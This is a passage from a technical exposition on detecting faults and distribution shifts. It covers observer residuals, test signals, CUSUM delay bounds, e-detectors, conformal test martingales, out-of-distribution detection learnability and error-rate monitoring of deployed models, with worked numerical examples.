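Ng and colleagues applied this to a simulated turbocharged car engine with seven sensors and 11 possible faults. With one residual per sensor, they counted only one fault, an error in the throttle's position, as distinguishable from all the others. But that fault triggered none of the seven residuals, so it could not be detected from them. Combining the same sensors in other ways gave 441 candidates for further residuals, from which an algorithm chose 14. With these, five faults became distinguishable, including the throttle error, which triggered five of the new residuals. The other six faults still could not be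 singled out, even though Ng and colleagues considered only one fault at a time.

Engineers can also design an observer to be unaffected by a particular disturbance, by choosing its equations so that the disturbance cancels out of the estimation error. This can't work if there are more disturbances to cancel than sensors. Esna Ashari and Feron built three such observers for a small laboratory helicopter attached to a stand. They pushed the helicopter sideways, then put a small mass on one propeller, then a heavy one on the main arm. Each observer's residual responded only to the fault that observer was designed to detect.

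Some faults cannot be told apart, however many residuals engineers compute. *Multiple Faults Estimation in Dynamical Systems* (2020) points out that no linear filter can separate two faults that affect the residuals only through their sum.

Unlisted faults are a greater worry than listed ones for a model's domain of validity. Kong and colleagues run one Kalman-type filter for each listed fault and use Bayes' rule to update each fault's probability from its filter's residuals. In their simulation of two water tanks, the true fault was missing from the list in 20% of trials. Bayes' rule on its own eventually gave the wrong answer in all of those trials, because the probabilities had to add up to one and some listed fault always ended up with the highest probability.

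Kong and colleagues therefore reject any candidate that fails the chi-squared test. If every candidate fails, they reset the probabilities to be equal, and if no candidate's probability ever reaches 95%, they conclude that the fault is not on the list. With these additions, the failure rate fell towards zero as the window of data grew. The method can recognize an unlisted fault only if its residuals fit none of the candidates.

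### When a fault leaves the residual small

Feedback can hide a fault. If a controller keeps the leaking tank at 500 mm by pumping in an extra millimetre a minute, the level looks normal. The residual still averages −2 mm, because the model uses the pump commands and predicts that the extra water will raise the level. This is a good reason to compute residuals from the inputs as well as the outputs.

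But this doesn't always help, because a controller that keeps the level steady avoids the large commands that would reveal some faults. Suppose that instead of the leak, the pump weakens and delivers only 70% of each command. As long as the controller makes corrections of about 1 mm, the shortfall is about 0.3 mm, too small to notice in a residual that normally varies by 2 mm. The car that cruises through rain without braking has the same problem.

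Esna Ashari and Feron saw the evidence of a fault partly disappear in this way on their helicopter. During a flight under feedback control, they reduced one control signal to 95% of its intended strength and the other to 30%. Two of the simple observer's three residuals clearly changed, but one of them returned to normal once the helicopter settled into its new steady state. A monitor that checked only that residual, and only occasionally, could have missed the fault.

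Other changes leave no lasting residual, whatever the controller does. Suppose the tank's sensor slips and then reads 4 mm too high. The residual averages 4 mm at first, then 2, 1 and 0.5 as the filter adjusts its estimate to match the readings. Within a few minutes the residual is back to normal and the estimated level is 4 mm too high. The readings are exactly what a working sensor would give if the water were 4 mm higher.

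In general, a change is undetectable from residuals if the changed plant, given the same inputs, produces readings that the old model could also have produced. The change then has effects only in directions the sensors do not measure. *Generic Detectability and Isolability of Topology Failures in Networked Linear Systems* (2020) gives a condition of this kind for networks in which a link fails. The failure can be detected only if it alters the outputs, and observing for longer doesn't help if it does not.

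A second sensor would reveal that the first had slipped. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) recommends measuring the same quantity in more than one way so that the readings can be checked against each other. Pumping in more water would not reveal the slip, because the true level and the faulty reading would rise by the same amount. But it would reveal the weak pump. A command to add 20 mm would fall 6 mm short, which is three standard deviations and would trigger the test about two times in three.

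### Adding a test signal

A driver who brakes gently on ice to check the grip is using a test signal, a deliberate input meant to show which model is right. A good test signal makes the candidate models predict different readings. Kong and colleagues measure the difference by squaring the gap between two predictions and dividing by the variance of the residual. For the healthy and weak pumps, this is 0.3²/4, or about 0.02, after a 1 mm correction, and 6²/4 = 9 after a 20 mm one. If this value is zero for every input the plant receives, the models can't be distinguished with any amount of data.

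In *Online input design for discrimination of linear models using concave minimization*, Noom, Soloviev and colleagues (2024) developed a way to choose test signals while the plant runs. After each measurement, their program updates the probability of every candidate model. It then plans the next five inputs to minimise an upper bound on the chance of picking the wrong model, applies the first of them, and plans again. The bound gives little weight to models that already look unlikely, so they have little effect on which inputs the program chooses.

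In simulations with five candidate models, heavy noise and limited input energy, the program assigned 98% probability to one model after a median of about 55 measurements. A test signal fixed in advance took 122. The fixed signal had to go through low frequencies and then high ones, regardless of the earlier readings.

Noom and colleagues also simulated a plant under feedback control, with five candidate models that differed only slightly. The controller held two outputs near target values of 3 and 5. Without a test signal, they could not reliably identify the right model. They then let the program move the targets by no more than 0.05, less than 1% of their combined size. After 400 steps, the probability of the correct model was close to one, and the outputs still roughly followed their targets.

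This is an impressive result for such a small disturbance, though it comes from a single demonstration in which the right model was one of the five. The program was also slow to identify the fault, which would take more than six minutes if each step lasted a second. Planning also takes time. In the simulations with an energy limit, versions of the method needed between 0.2 and 0.9 seconds of computation per measurement, which is too slow for a plant that needs adjusting many times a second.

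A test signal can help a lot when the ordinary inputs reveal little. Kong and colleagues simulated a satellite orbiting Mars that might lose some of its turning power around one of three axes. With the inputs from the satellite's normal controller, their method failed in more than 45% of trials, even with a long window of data. With inputs chosen to separate the candidate faults, the failure rate dropped quickly. The improvement was smaller when they halved the permitted strength of the inputs.

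A test signal disturbs a plant that may already be faulty, so engineers have to consider whether the test is safe. *AI Space Cortex* (2025) describes a planner that chooses a spacecraft's movements to distinguish between possible faults while limiting the probability of a collision. In tests on a free-floating spacecraft simulator, it located faults faster than passive monitoring and avoided collisions more reliably. But a planner can calculate the risk of a manoeuvre only from the models it has. If none of them covers the real fault, the manoeuvre may be more dangerous than calculated.

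## How quickly can a change in a stream of data be detected?

The leak in the tank moved the average residual by one standard deviation. A test that judged each reading separately took about 17 readings to detect it and gave a false alarm every 100 readings. Adding up evidence across readings works much better. Statisticians, who call this problem quickest change detection, have proved limits on how fast any such method can be.

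Observations arrive one at a time, following one probability distribution until some unknown moment, the change point, and another afterwards. The aim is to raise an alarm soon after the change point without raising many before it. The usual measure of false alarms is the average run length, the expected number of observations before a false alarm when nothing has changed. False alarms usually come at a roughly constant rate, so with an average run length of 10,000, the chance of one is about 10% within 1,000 observations and 63% within 10,000.

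### Adding up the evidence

In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed the cumulative sum procedure, or CUSUM. It gives each observation x a score,

ℓ(x) = ln(f₁(x)/f₀(x)),

where f₀ is the probability density before the change and f₁ is the density after it. The score is positive if x is more probable under the new distribution than under the old one. CUSUM adds up the scores but never lets the total fall below zero:

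Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + ℓ(xₙ)), with W₀ = 0.

The alarm sounds when W reaches a threshold. The average score is negative before the change, so W keeps returning to zero, and positive afterward, so W climbs. Without the floor at zero, W would become very negative over a long quiet period, and the evidence after the change would first have to cancel that negative total.

For the leaking tank, the score is −(r + 1)/2, where r is the residual in millimetres. Residuals of −3, 1, −4 and −2 mm score 1, −1, 1.5 and 0.5, so the running total is 1, 0, 1.5 and then 2. None of these residuals would trigger the earlier test, which required a residual of more than 5.15 mm.

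### The limit on speed

In 1971 Gary Lorden proved a lower limit on the worst-case delay of any detector, provided the observations are independent. The worst case combines the least favourable change point with the least favourable data before it. For a large average run length g, this delay is at least about ln(g)/K, and CUSUM achieves this limit. In 1986 George Moustakides proved that a slightly modified CUSUM has the smallest possible worst-case delay for every g. In 1998 Tze Leung Lai extended the limit to a less pessimistic measure, the average delay given that no false alarm came first. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) surveys these results.

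K is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the new distribution from the old, which is the average of ℓ(x) when x comes from the new distribution. It measures how much evidence of the change an observation provides on average after the change. K is close to zero if the two distributions are nearly the same, and infinite if the new distribution can produce values that were impossible before, because one such value proves that the change has happened. The limit is therefore the evidence needed, ln(g), divided by the average evidence per observation. Because of the logarithm, making false alarms ten times rarer adds only about 2.3/K observations to the delay.

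If the data follow a bell curve and the mean shifts by δ standard deviations, K is δ²/2. A shift of one standard deviation therefore gives K = 0.5. With an average run length of 10,000, ln(g) is 9.21 and the delay is about 18 observations. A rule that judges each observation alone would need a threshold of 3.72 standard deviations to have the same average run length. After the shift, only 0.33% of observations would exceed that threshold, so the rule would take about 300 observations to detect the change. For the tank, with one reading a minute, the delays are about 18 minutes and five hours, with a false alarm about once a week in both cases.

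For a shift of 0.1 standard deviations, K is only 0.005 and the formula gives about 1,840 observations. The single-observation rule would take about 6,700, which is not much less than its average time between false alarms.

Judging each observation on its own makes sense for large shifts. If the mean moves by four standard deviations, the rule needs only 1.6 observations on average to detect the change. Xie and colleagues cite a proof that this rule maximises the chance of detecting a change at the moment it occurs.

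The formula ln(g)/K is accurate only for very large g, and at 10,000 it overstates the delay. A standard approximation, which treats the CUSUM total as moving continuously, gives

g ≈ (eᵇ − b − 1)/K and delay ≈ (b − 1 + e⁻ᵇ)/K,

where b is the threshold, raised slightly because the real total moves in jumps. For g = 10,000, the delay is about 15 observations for a shift of one standard deviation and about 600 for a shift of 0.1. The correction is much larger for the small shift because the total then moves slowly. Chance has fewer separate opportunities to carry it up to the threshold, so a lower threshold is enough.

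Individual runs vary a lot around these averages. Xie and colleagues plot a run in which the mean shifts by 0.1 standard deviations after 500 observations. With a threshold of 2, CUSUM raises the alarm 60 observations after the shift. By the same approximation, this threshold gives a false alarm about every 1,000 observations and an average delay of about 250, so detection in this run was much faster than average. A threshold of 1 would have caused a false alarm at observation 112.

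Xie and colleagues point out that 60 observations take two months at one a day, but only a second at 60 a second. The limit applies to the number of observations, not to time. The harm a delay does therefore depends on how much the world changes between observations, which the agent using the model may control.

### When the new distribution is unknown

To use CUSUM, engineers have to specify the distribution of the data after the change. They may be able to do this for a leak, but not for a fault that nobody has thought of.

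A wrong guess about the shift can greatly delay detection. At an average run length of 10,000, a CUSUM designed for a shift of one standard deviation takes about 2,800 observations to detect a shift of 0.1 standard deviations, while one designed for that smaller shift takes 600. Guessing too small a shift adds less delay. A CUSUM designed for a shift of 0.1 standard deviations detects a shift of one standard deviation after about 42 observations instead of 15. But if the mean moves in the opposite direction from the one guessed, the scores fall and an alarm becomes less likely than if nothing had changed.

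One remedy is a likelihood-ratio scan. After each observation, the program tries every change point and every new distribution within some family, and keeps the combination that fits best. For a bell curve with a known starting mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, the score for a change m observations ago is mx̄²/2, where x̄ is the average of those m observations. Twenty observations that average 0.9 score 8.1, and so do 405 observations that average 0.2. A single threshold can therefore detect both large and small shifts in either direction, though small ones take longer.

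The scan gives a high score more opportunities to arise by chance, so the threshold must be higher. The number of possible change points also grows with every observation, and so does the computation unless the program discards some of them. The scan still relies on the family of distributions being right.

E-detectors, which Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo introduced in 2023, can work with much broader families, such as all distributions between 0 and 1 with a given mean. They are easiest to understand as betting. Suppose that at every observation a new gambler arrives with £1 and starts betting that a change has just happened, at odds that give no gambler an expected profit if there has been no change. The monitor raises an alarm when the gamblers' combined wealth reaches a chosen threshold, such as £10,000. Without a change, their expected wealth at the alarm can't exceed the expected amount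 they have brought in, which is £1 per observation. The average number of observations before a false alarm, called the average run length, is therefore at least 10,000.

*Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (Saha and Ramdas, 2026) extends this to cases where the distribution before the change is also unknown. In effect, the method keeps a separate total for each distribution that the data might have followed all along, and it raises an alarm only when every total has reached the threshold. The observations after the change cannot bring every total to the threshold on their own, because they are consistent with the new distribution having applied from the start, and only the earlier observations can rule that out.

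In a simulation, Saha and Ramdas shifted the mean of a bell curve by one standard deviation after 500 observations. They set the guaranteed average run length to 1,000, for which ln(g)/K is 13.8. Their e-detector took 17.3 observations on average to detect the shift, and an older method for the same problem took 28.5. A CUSUM designed for exactly this change would take about 10, by the approximation above. Not knowing either mean therefore delayed detection by about seven observations, which seems small. But the e-detector used a known bound on the noise and had 500 observations to learn what was normal.

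### Betting against "nothing has changed"

Another approach assumes no particular family of distributions. It first reduces each observation to a single number, such as how uncertain an image classifier is about a photograph. *Testing For Distribution Shifts with Conditional Conformal Test Martingales* (Shaer, Bar and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual version, in which the monitor ranks each new number against a pool of earlier ones. The conformal p-value is roughly the fraction of the pool that is smaller than the new number. If nothing has changed, the new number is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so the p-value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, whatever distribution the numbers follow.

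A gambler starts with one pound and bets on each p-value before seeing it. The bet multiplies the gambler's wealth by

1 + η(p − 0.5),

where the gambler chooses η between −2 and 2 on the basis of earlier p-values. With η = 1, a p-value of 0.9 turns £1 into £1.40 and a p-value of 0.1 turns it into 60p. As long as nothing has changed, p averages 0.5 and the bet is fair. If the numbers start to come out higher than before, p averages more than 0.5, and a gambler with a positive η will tend to get richer. The wealth is a test martingale, which means that while nothing has changed, its expected value after the next bet equals its present value.

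By Ville's inequality (1939), the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α. If the gambler plans to stop on reaching £20, fair bets can't raise the expected wealth above the initial £1, so the chance of ever holding £20 is at most one in 20. A monitor that raises its alarm at £20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm over its whole lifetime. Kurečka and colleagues require this guarantee of a valid monitor. It is much stronger than a long average run length, because a monitor with a long average run length can still be certain to raise a false alarm eventually.

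### How a growing pool hides a change

The usual version of this test adds every new number to the pool. After a change, the monitor therefore compares new data partly with other data from after the change. Shaer and colleagues call this problem test-time contamination.

Suppose the numbers follow a bell curve and rise by one standard deviation after 300 observations. The first number after the change has a 76% chance of exceeding any given number from before it, so its p-value averages 0.76. But a new number has only a 50% chance of exceeding another new number, so the average p-value falls as new numbers join the pool. It is 0.63 once the pool contains 300 old numbers and 300 new ones, and 0.53 with 2,700 new ones, which is close to the 0.5 expected if nothing had changed. If the gambler has not reached £20 by then, further progress is slow. Shaer and colleagues found the same drift back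 towards 0.5 in a simulation, and they note that the usual test has no general guarantee of ever detecting a change.

Contamination makes slow drift harder to detect, because many slightly shifted numbers enter the pool before any of them looks unusual. Suppose that after 1,000 ordinary observations, the mean rises steadily by one standard deviation over the next 10,000. At the end of the rise, a new number is on average only 0.55 standard deviations above the pool's mean, whereas just after a sudden change of the same size it would be a full standard deviation above. If the drift then stops, the difference shrinks further as more numbers enter the pool.

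The usual test can miss changes that matter. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) describes 50 runs of it on a shift that lowered a classifier's accuracy by more than 10%. The gamblers' wealth did not grow when the shift was present from the start, because the test had no earlier data to compare with. When the shift came after a period of normal operation, only a small fraction of the runs detected it.

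### Comparing with a fixed reference set

Ranking every new number against the same reference set, collected before monitoring begins, could fix this, but it makes the bets unfair. If the numbers in the reference set happen to be slightly low, new numbers will keep tending to rank slightly too high, and a gambler who learns this will get rich even though nothing has changed. Shaer and colleagues confirmed that a simple version of this method raises too many false alarms, especially when the reference set is small.

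Their solution is to tax each bet in proportion to its size, so that a gambler cannot profit from the reference set's errors. The tax rate depends on a bound on those errors,

ε = √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)),

where n is the size of the reference set and δ is the accepted probability that the bound fails. With 1,000 reference numbers and δ = 0.1, ε is about 0.039. The gambler can then expect to profit only if the average p-value differs from 0.5 by more than 0.039.

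The tax therefore makes some small changes undetectable. In normally distributed data, a lasting shift of less than about 0.14 standard deviations would typically move the average p-value too little to offset the tax, however long the monitor ran. Detecting a shift of 0.1 standard deviations would take a reference set of about 1,900.

The method works well for larger changes. Shaer and colleagues tested it on ImageNet-C, a set of photographs with added noise, blur, weather effects and digital distortions. It detected the corrupted photographs sooner than the usual test if the reference set contained at least about 500 clean ones. It was also faster in simulations of gradual drift. The method guarantees a lifetime false-alarm probability of at most 5%, but only if the bound on the reference set's errors holds. With δ = 0.1, the guaranteed limit on the overall chance of a false alarm is 14.5%,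 although the measured rates stayed below 5%.

Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, found a way to avoid the tax. The n reference numbers divide the number line into n + 1 gaps. Kuang and Xia proved that if nothing has changed, the probability that the t-th new number falls into a particular gap is exactly

(1 + N)/(n + t),

where N is how many earlier new numbers have fallen into it. A gap that is too wide by chance will collect more numbers than its share, and the formula adjusts the odds to match. Bets at these odds are fair, so the 5% guarantee applies overall.

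In nine simulated settings with sudden, delayed and gradual shifts, this method needed 10% to 23% fewer observations than Shaer and colleagues' method to reach an 80% chance of detection. The advantage was much greater when the reference set was very small. On corrupted images, with only 30 clean images for reference, this method needed 23 observations, the usual test with its growing pool needed 61, and the method with the tax needed 3,757.

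Kuang and Xia also show that a bet on the average rank can miss a change in spread. If the numbers spread out around the same centre, high and low ranks both become more common, so the average rank does not move. When the standard deviation rose from 1 to 1.5, the methods that bet on the average rank almost never detected the change within 1,000 observations. A bet on how far each rank is from the middle almost always did. Dividing the initial pound equally between the two kinds of bet worked nearly as well as the better one in each case.

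More fundamentally, a fixed reference set limits detection because new data adds no information about the old distribution, even though an endless stream of it can reveal the new distribution exactly. Kuang and Xia use this to derive an upper limit on the chance of ever detecting a shift, which applies to every method with the same guarantee. For a normal distribution and a shift of 0.1 standard deviations, the limit is 26% with 100 reference observations and 94% with 1,000.

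Saha and Ramdas prove a similar limit for monitors that start without a reference set. If the mean shifts by one standard deviation after only five observations, a monitor with a lifetime false-alarm probability of 0.1% has at most a 46% chance of ever detecting it. To detect later changes, engineers therefore need to collect enough data while they are confident the model is still valid.

### The price of a lifetime guarantee

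Most changes come after a long quiet period, during which losing bets and taxes reduce the wealth of a gambler who has only £1. The gambler then has to win that money back after the change. CUSUM avoids this with its floor at zero. The gambler can't do the same, because topping the wealth back up to £1 after every loss would break the guarantee that Ville's inequality provides.

Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, measured how the timing of a shift affects how quickly Shaer and colleagues' method detects it. For a shift of one standard deviation, the median delay was 24 observations if the shift came at the start, but 216 if it came after 4,000 ordinary observations.

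Their remedy is to divide the initial pound among a whole series of gamblers. One starts betting at the first observation, another at the second, and so on without end, and each keeps its share in cash until its turn. The gambler who starts just after the change has lost nothing. The disadvantage is that an endless series of shares has to add up to one pound, so the later shares are tiny. The gambler who starts after 4,000 observations has about 2.5 millionths of a pound and must multiply it 8 million times to reach £20. But successful bets make wealth grow exponentially, so the delay increases only with the logarithm of the quiet period. (E-detectors avoid even this cost by giving each gambler a fresh pound, but they guarantee only an average run length.)

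Liu and colleagues also prove that under any method with a lifetime guarantee, the detection delay must grow with the logarithm of the time before the change, even if the method's designers know both distributions exactly. Such a guarantee limits the chance of a false alarm over the monitor's whole lifetime to at most α. The observations from number t to number 2t can be divided into about t/d windows of length d. If nothing changes, the chances of an alarm in each window add up to at most α, so in at least one window the chance is no more than αd/t. If the change comes just before that window, a monitor that detects it within d observations must be likely to raise an alarm there. Only the d observations in the window can raise the chance of an alarm that much, and on average they provide evidence of dK. This has to be roughly ln(t/(αd)) or more, so d must grow with the logarithm of t.

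The theorem concerns the worst change time between t and 2t, and the delay it guarantees is only about a quarter of ln(t/α)/K. Saha and Ramdas prove a similar limit without the factor of a quarter, for monitors that must detect a change within d observations with a fixed probability. Their result implies that each tenfold increase in the quiet period adds about 2.3/K observations, which is about five for a shift of one standard deviation and 460 for a shift of 0.1 standard deviations. *Finite-Horizon Quickest Change Detection Balancing Latency with False Alarm Probability* (2025) finds the same kind of growth when the monitoring period has a fixed length. In contrast, the worst-case delay of classical CUSUM is the same whenever the change comes.

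Dividing the pound can make detection much faster. After the longest quiet periods in their tests, Liu and colleagues' method detected changes 2.0 to 4.2 times as fast as Shaer and colleagues' on simulated data, and 3.4 to 5.3 times as fast on ImageNet-C. After 8,000 clean photographs, with another 1,000 for reference, Liu and colleagues' method needed a median of 51 corrupted photographs to detect the change, while Shaer and colleagues' needed 245. When a simulated change came immediately, the two methods were about equally fast.

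These figures partly reflect the settings of the slower method, which its designers tuned for early changes. Comparisons between detectors can also mislead if the detectors start with different information. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) reports that a betting test seemed to outperform a standard statistical test when only a small part of the data had shifted, but that the advantage came from differences in the reference information the tests received. Liu and colleagues did give both methods the same reference set. However, their method needs more computation as it runs. Even with an efficient algorithm, the total computation over T observations grows in proportion to T² ln T, which would become a burden for a monitor that has to run for years.

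A fast alarm is useful only if the change matters. All these methods respond to a change in the distribution of the number they monitor, and K measures how visible that change is, not how much it harms a model's predictions. A new camera lens might produce images that are easy to tell from the old ones but just as easy to classify. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a weighted version of the conformal test. The test adapts to mild covariate shifts, in which only the inputs change, and is designed to raise an alarm for concept shifts and for inputs too far outside the earlier data for it to adapt.

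## Do unfamiliar inputs show that a learned model has become unreliable?

Unfamiliar inputs are a reason to check a learned model, but on their own they are weak evidence that it has become unreliable, since a model may predict accurately on unfamiliar inputs and fail on ones that look ordinary. Engineers monitor inputs anyway because they are always available, while the true outcome, or label, may arrive much later or not at all. For example, a bank that predicts whether a borrower will repay has the application at once but may wait years to learn the outcome.

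### Comparing old inputs with new ones

A two-sample test checks whether two sets of data could plausibly have come from the same distribution. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test is a common choice when each data point is a single number. For every value, it compares the fraction of each set at or below that value. The test statistic is the largest difference between the two fractions.

Images are harder to test because they contain many numbers. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784, and as with range checks, more tests produce more false alarms. The Bonferroni correction, a standard remedy, divides the accepted false-alarm rate by the number of tests. For an overall rate of 5%, an alarm then requires at least one pixel to differ at the 0.006% significance level, so small changes are easy to miss.

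Researchers therefore usually reduce each input to a few numbers first. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared ways to do this on handwritten digits and small colour photographs. They altered the new images, for instance by adding noise, rotating them or leaving out examples of one class, and counted how often each method detected the change at the 5% level. The best method used the ten probabilities, one per class, that an ordinary image classifier gives each image, so ten Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests are enough.

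Another method trains a second classifier to tell old images from new ones, then tests it on images it was not trained on. If nothing has changed, its answers will be no better than random guesses. With 100 test images, half of them old, 59 correct answers would be significant at the 5% level.

| What the test used | Changes detected with 100 new images | With 1,000 | With 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
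| Image classifier's probabilities | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Raw pixels | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Old-or-new classifier | 21% | 51% | 67% |

The old-or-new classifier detects changes poorly when it has few images, partly because it uses half of them for training. But it picks out the images that look least like the old ones, which helps people understand an alarm. The size of the change affects detection even more than the choice of method. With 100 images, the best method detected 82% of large changes but only 14% of small ones.

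Each of these tests is valid for a single comparison. A monitor that ran one every day at the 5% level, on fresh data, would have a 51% chance of at least one false alarm within two weeks. Rabanser and colleagues left continuous monitoring to future work. Test martingales can now do it with a guaranteed limit on the chance of a false alarm.

### Harmless shifts and invisible ones

With enough data, a test will detect differences that don't matter in practice. A classifier trained to tell old images from new ones needs to be right on only 50.8% of 10,000 images for the result to be statistically significant. Rabanser and colleagues even found a shift between the standard training and test sets of handwritten digits, which are supposed to be a random split. The sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right. In another experiment, the old photographs showed 100 objects from one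 range of angles and the new ones showed them from the opposite range. The tests detected the change, but it did not reduce the object classifier's accuracy.

Missing a harmful change is usually worse than raising an alarm about a harmless one. Prinster and colleagues give the example of a hospital model that predicts a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection, from the patient's age. If more young adults arrive, the inputs shift but the predictions become easier. If a new microbe makes children unusually ill, the model's predictions for children become wrong, even though the mix of ages is the same as before.

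No test on inputs alone can detect every case in which a learned model has become unreliable. Suppose a warehouse robot has learned that red boxes slide when it pushes them and blue boxes tip over. If the supplier then swaps the colours, the boxes will still look familiar, but the robot's predictions will be wrong.

| Box | Share of boxes, before and after | Result of a push before | Result of a push after |
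|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 50% | slides | tips over |
| Blue | 50% | tips over | slides |

The model goes from always right to always wrong, but everything a monitor could compute from the inputs, including the model's predictions and confidence, has the same distribution as before. A monitor without labels is therefore as likely to raise an alarm in a week before the swap as in a week after it. If it has a 1% chance of a false alarm each week, it also has only a 1% chance each week of detecting the swap. Even the total number of boxes that tip over stays the same, so a monitor has to match each outcome to its box to detect the swap.

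Labelling a few inputs can help in less extreme cases. Rabanser and colleagues suggest asking a person to label the inputs that look least familiar, then checking the model's answers on those. In their experiments, this distinguished harmful shifts from harmless ones with labels for 0.1% to 1% of the images. The method would not help the robot, because none of its boxes look unfamiliar.

### Can a detector learn from familiar data alone?

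Out-of-distribution detection judges inputs one at a time and flags those that do not belong to the training distribution. In 2022 Fang, Li and colleagues proved limits on this in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* In their setting, a learning algorithm receives labelled examples from a familiar distribution and none from the unfamiliar one, whose classes are absent from training. It must produce a classifier that sorts familiar inputs into their classes and flags unfamiliar ones, when an unknown share α of the inputs is unfamiliar.

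Fang and colleagues call the task learnable if the algorithm's expected error approaches that of the best classifier available to it as the training set grows. A single rate of convergence must apply to every pair of distributions considered.

The main obstacle is overlap. A fixed classifier's error is

(1 − α) × (error on familiar inputs) + α × (error on unfamiliar inputs),

which is a straight line when plotted against α. The algorithm cannot adapt its classifier to α, so it can match the best possible error at every α only if that error is a straight line too. Now suppose that familiar and unfamiliar inputs look identical. Accepting them all gives an error of α, and flagging them all gives 1 − α. The best possible error is the smaller of the two, which rises to 50% and falls again, so no single classifier achieves it throughout. It follows that the task is not learnable if every pair of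 distributions is possible.

Fang and colleagues proved that, even if familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap, ordinary neural networks can learn to tell them apart only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but the exception is of little practical use. There are about 10^1,888 possible greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels, and for a detector with a single familiar class, the theorem also requires a model that can represent almost every way of dividing those images into familiar and unfamiliar.

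More useful exceptions restrict the distributions. With finitely many familiar distributions, the task is learnable if and only if, for each one, a single classifier can be nearly optimal on it and on every unfamiliar distribution that might accompany it. The task can also be learnable if a gap separates familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones, as it plausibly does for handwritten digits and photographs of textures. Digits and letters are harder to separate because a zero may look just like an O.

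In an extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), Fang, Li and colleagues proved similar limits even for detectors that only have to rank familiar inputs above unfamiliar ones, without setting a threshold.

In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) studied a weaker requirement for learnability, in which the amount of training data needed may depend on the distribution. Even if the algorithm can choose any classifier, a lack of overlap between in-distribution and OOD inputs does not guarantee learnability, because infinitely many pairs of distributions fit any finite set of examples. But the task becomes learnable if the two kinds of inputs are separated by more than some known distance τ, because the detector can then safely accept every input within τ of a training example.

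This may take a lot of data. If the familiar inputs fill a 20-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, and τ is 0.5, each training example covers about one 40-millionth of the cube, so covering all of it would take at least 40 million examples. Real inputs usually vary in fewer directions, which reduces the number needed, but someone still has to know how wide the gap is.

The theorem does not apply to two-sample tests, which use a whole batch of new inputs. Suppose the inputs follow a bell curve and shift by one standard deviation. The best guess about whether a single input is old or new is right only 69% of the time, but the averages of 100 old inputs and 100 new ones will typically differ by about seven standard errors. A batch can therefore reveal a shift even when old and new inputs overlap too much to be told apart reliably one at a time. But even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs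 would not solve the robot's problem, because all its boxes are familiar.

### Tracking the errors themselves

Where labels do arrive, a monitor can track the model's error rate directly. Podkopaev and Ramdas propose a way to do this in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*. They use labelled data from before deployment to calculate an upper limit U on the original error rate. As new labels arrive, they update a lower limit Lₜ on the average error rate since deployment. The alarm sounds when

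Lₜ > U + ε,

where ε is the increase that users are willing to tolerate. Both limits hold with high probability, and Lₜ allows for continuous checking, so the monitor has a lifetime limit on false alarms. This holds for any kind of shift, including gradual drift. Labels can arrive late or in batches, and for only some of the cases, though those cases then need to be representative.

The method ignores harmless shifts, but it can be slow to detect harmful ones. Suppose a model was wrong on 10% of 1,000 labelled cases. A standard bound with a 2.5% chance of failure puts U, the upper limit on the model's original error rate, at 14.3%. If ε, the tolerated increase, is 5 percentage points, the monitor is unlikely ever to raise an alarm for an error rate below 19.3%. Podkopaev and Ramdas recommend tighter bounds, which reduce this margin.

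Averaging errors over the whole period since deployment delays detection further. If the error rate jumps from 5% to 25% after 10,000 cases, the average takes another 3,333 cases to reach 10%. Podkopaev and Ramdas's method can avoid this delay by starting a new test at every observation, but the computation then grows with the square of the number of observations.

Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, adapted the method for cases where no new labels arrive. They train a second model to estimate the first model's error on each input, and raise an alarm if the share of inputs with a high estimated error grows too much. In tests on data such as house prices and bicycle hire, the estimates explained less than 30% of the variation in the true errors, but the second model still flagged between 40% and 90% of the high-error cases. Usually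 fewer than a quarter of its flags were wrong.

These tests suited the method, because Amoukou and colleagues created the shifts by withholding some kinds of case from training and reintroducing them later, and the second model could learn which cases were difficult. The limit on false alarms also depends on the assumption that cases with a high estimated error but a low true error do not become more common. Amoukou and colleagues found only small violations of this assumption, but it protects only against false alarms. If the robot used this method, the estimates would stay the same after the colours were swapped, so the monitor would miss the change.

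### Adapting to mild shifts

WATCH, the weighted conformal test from Prinster and colleagues, runs two betting tests side by side. One uses only the inputs, while the other ranks each new model error among the errors on earlier cases and therefore needs labels.

When the input test detects a change, WATCH starts weighting the earlier cases so that, as a group, they resemble the new ones. For example, if young adults have become twice as common, the error on each earlier young adult counts double. The weights come from a classifier that estimates whether an input is old or new. If the classifier was trained on equal numbers of each and gives an input an 80% chance of being new, the weight is 0.8/0.2 = 4.

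If outcomes still depend on inputs in the same way and the weights are accurate, the new errors rank no higher or lower than expected. Otherwise, the error test tends to raise an alarm. WATCH attributes the alarm to an extreme covariate shift if the input test has also detected a change, and to a concept shift if it hasn't. This diagnosis could be wrong when both shifts happen at once.

Prinster and colleagues tested WATCH on a survey of medical spending in which the mix of people changed after 500 cases. The model gave each person a range that was supposed to contain the true value 90% of the time, and after the change the ranges contained it even more often. An ordinary conformal test raised an alarm anyway. WATCH narrowed the ranges, which still contained the true value about 90% of the time, and raised no alarm. On photographs, WATCH raised no alarm when fewer than half the images were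 slightly brightened, or when 60% were brightened more strongly. It raised an alarm when 70% were severely brightened.

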